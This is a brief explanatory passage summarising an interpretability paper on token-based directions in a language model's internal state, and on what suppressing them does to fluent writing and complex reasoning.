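*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, computes a direction for each vocabulary token, based on how a change in the state affects the chance that the model will produce that token now or later. Only a fairly small number of these directions are strongly active at once. With this part of the state suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Fluent writing is the broader task, yet it survived better, so breadth may not be the only thing that matters. The experiment doesn't show how many directions either ability needs, because there are more token directions than dimensions, and together they may span the whole state.
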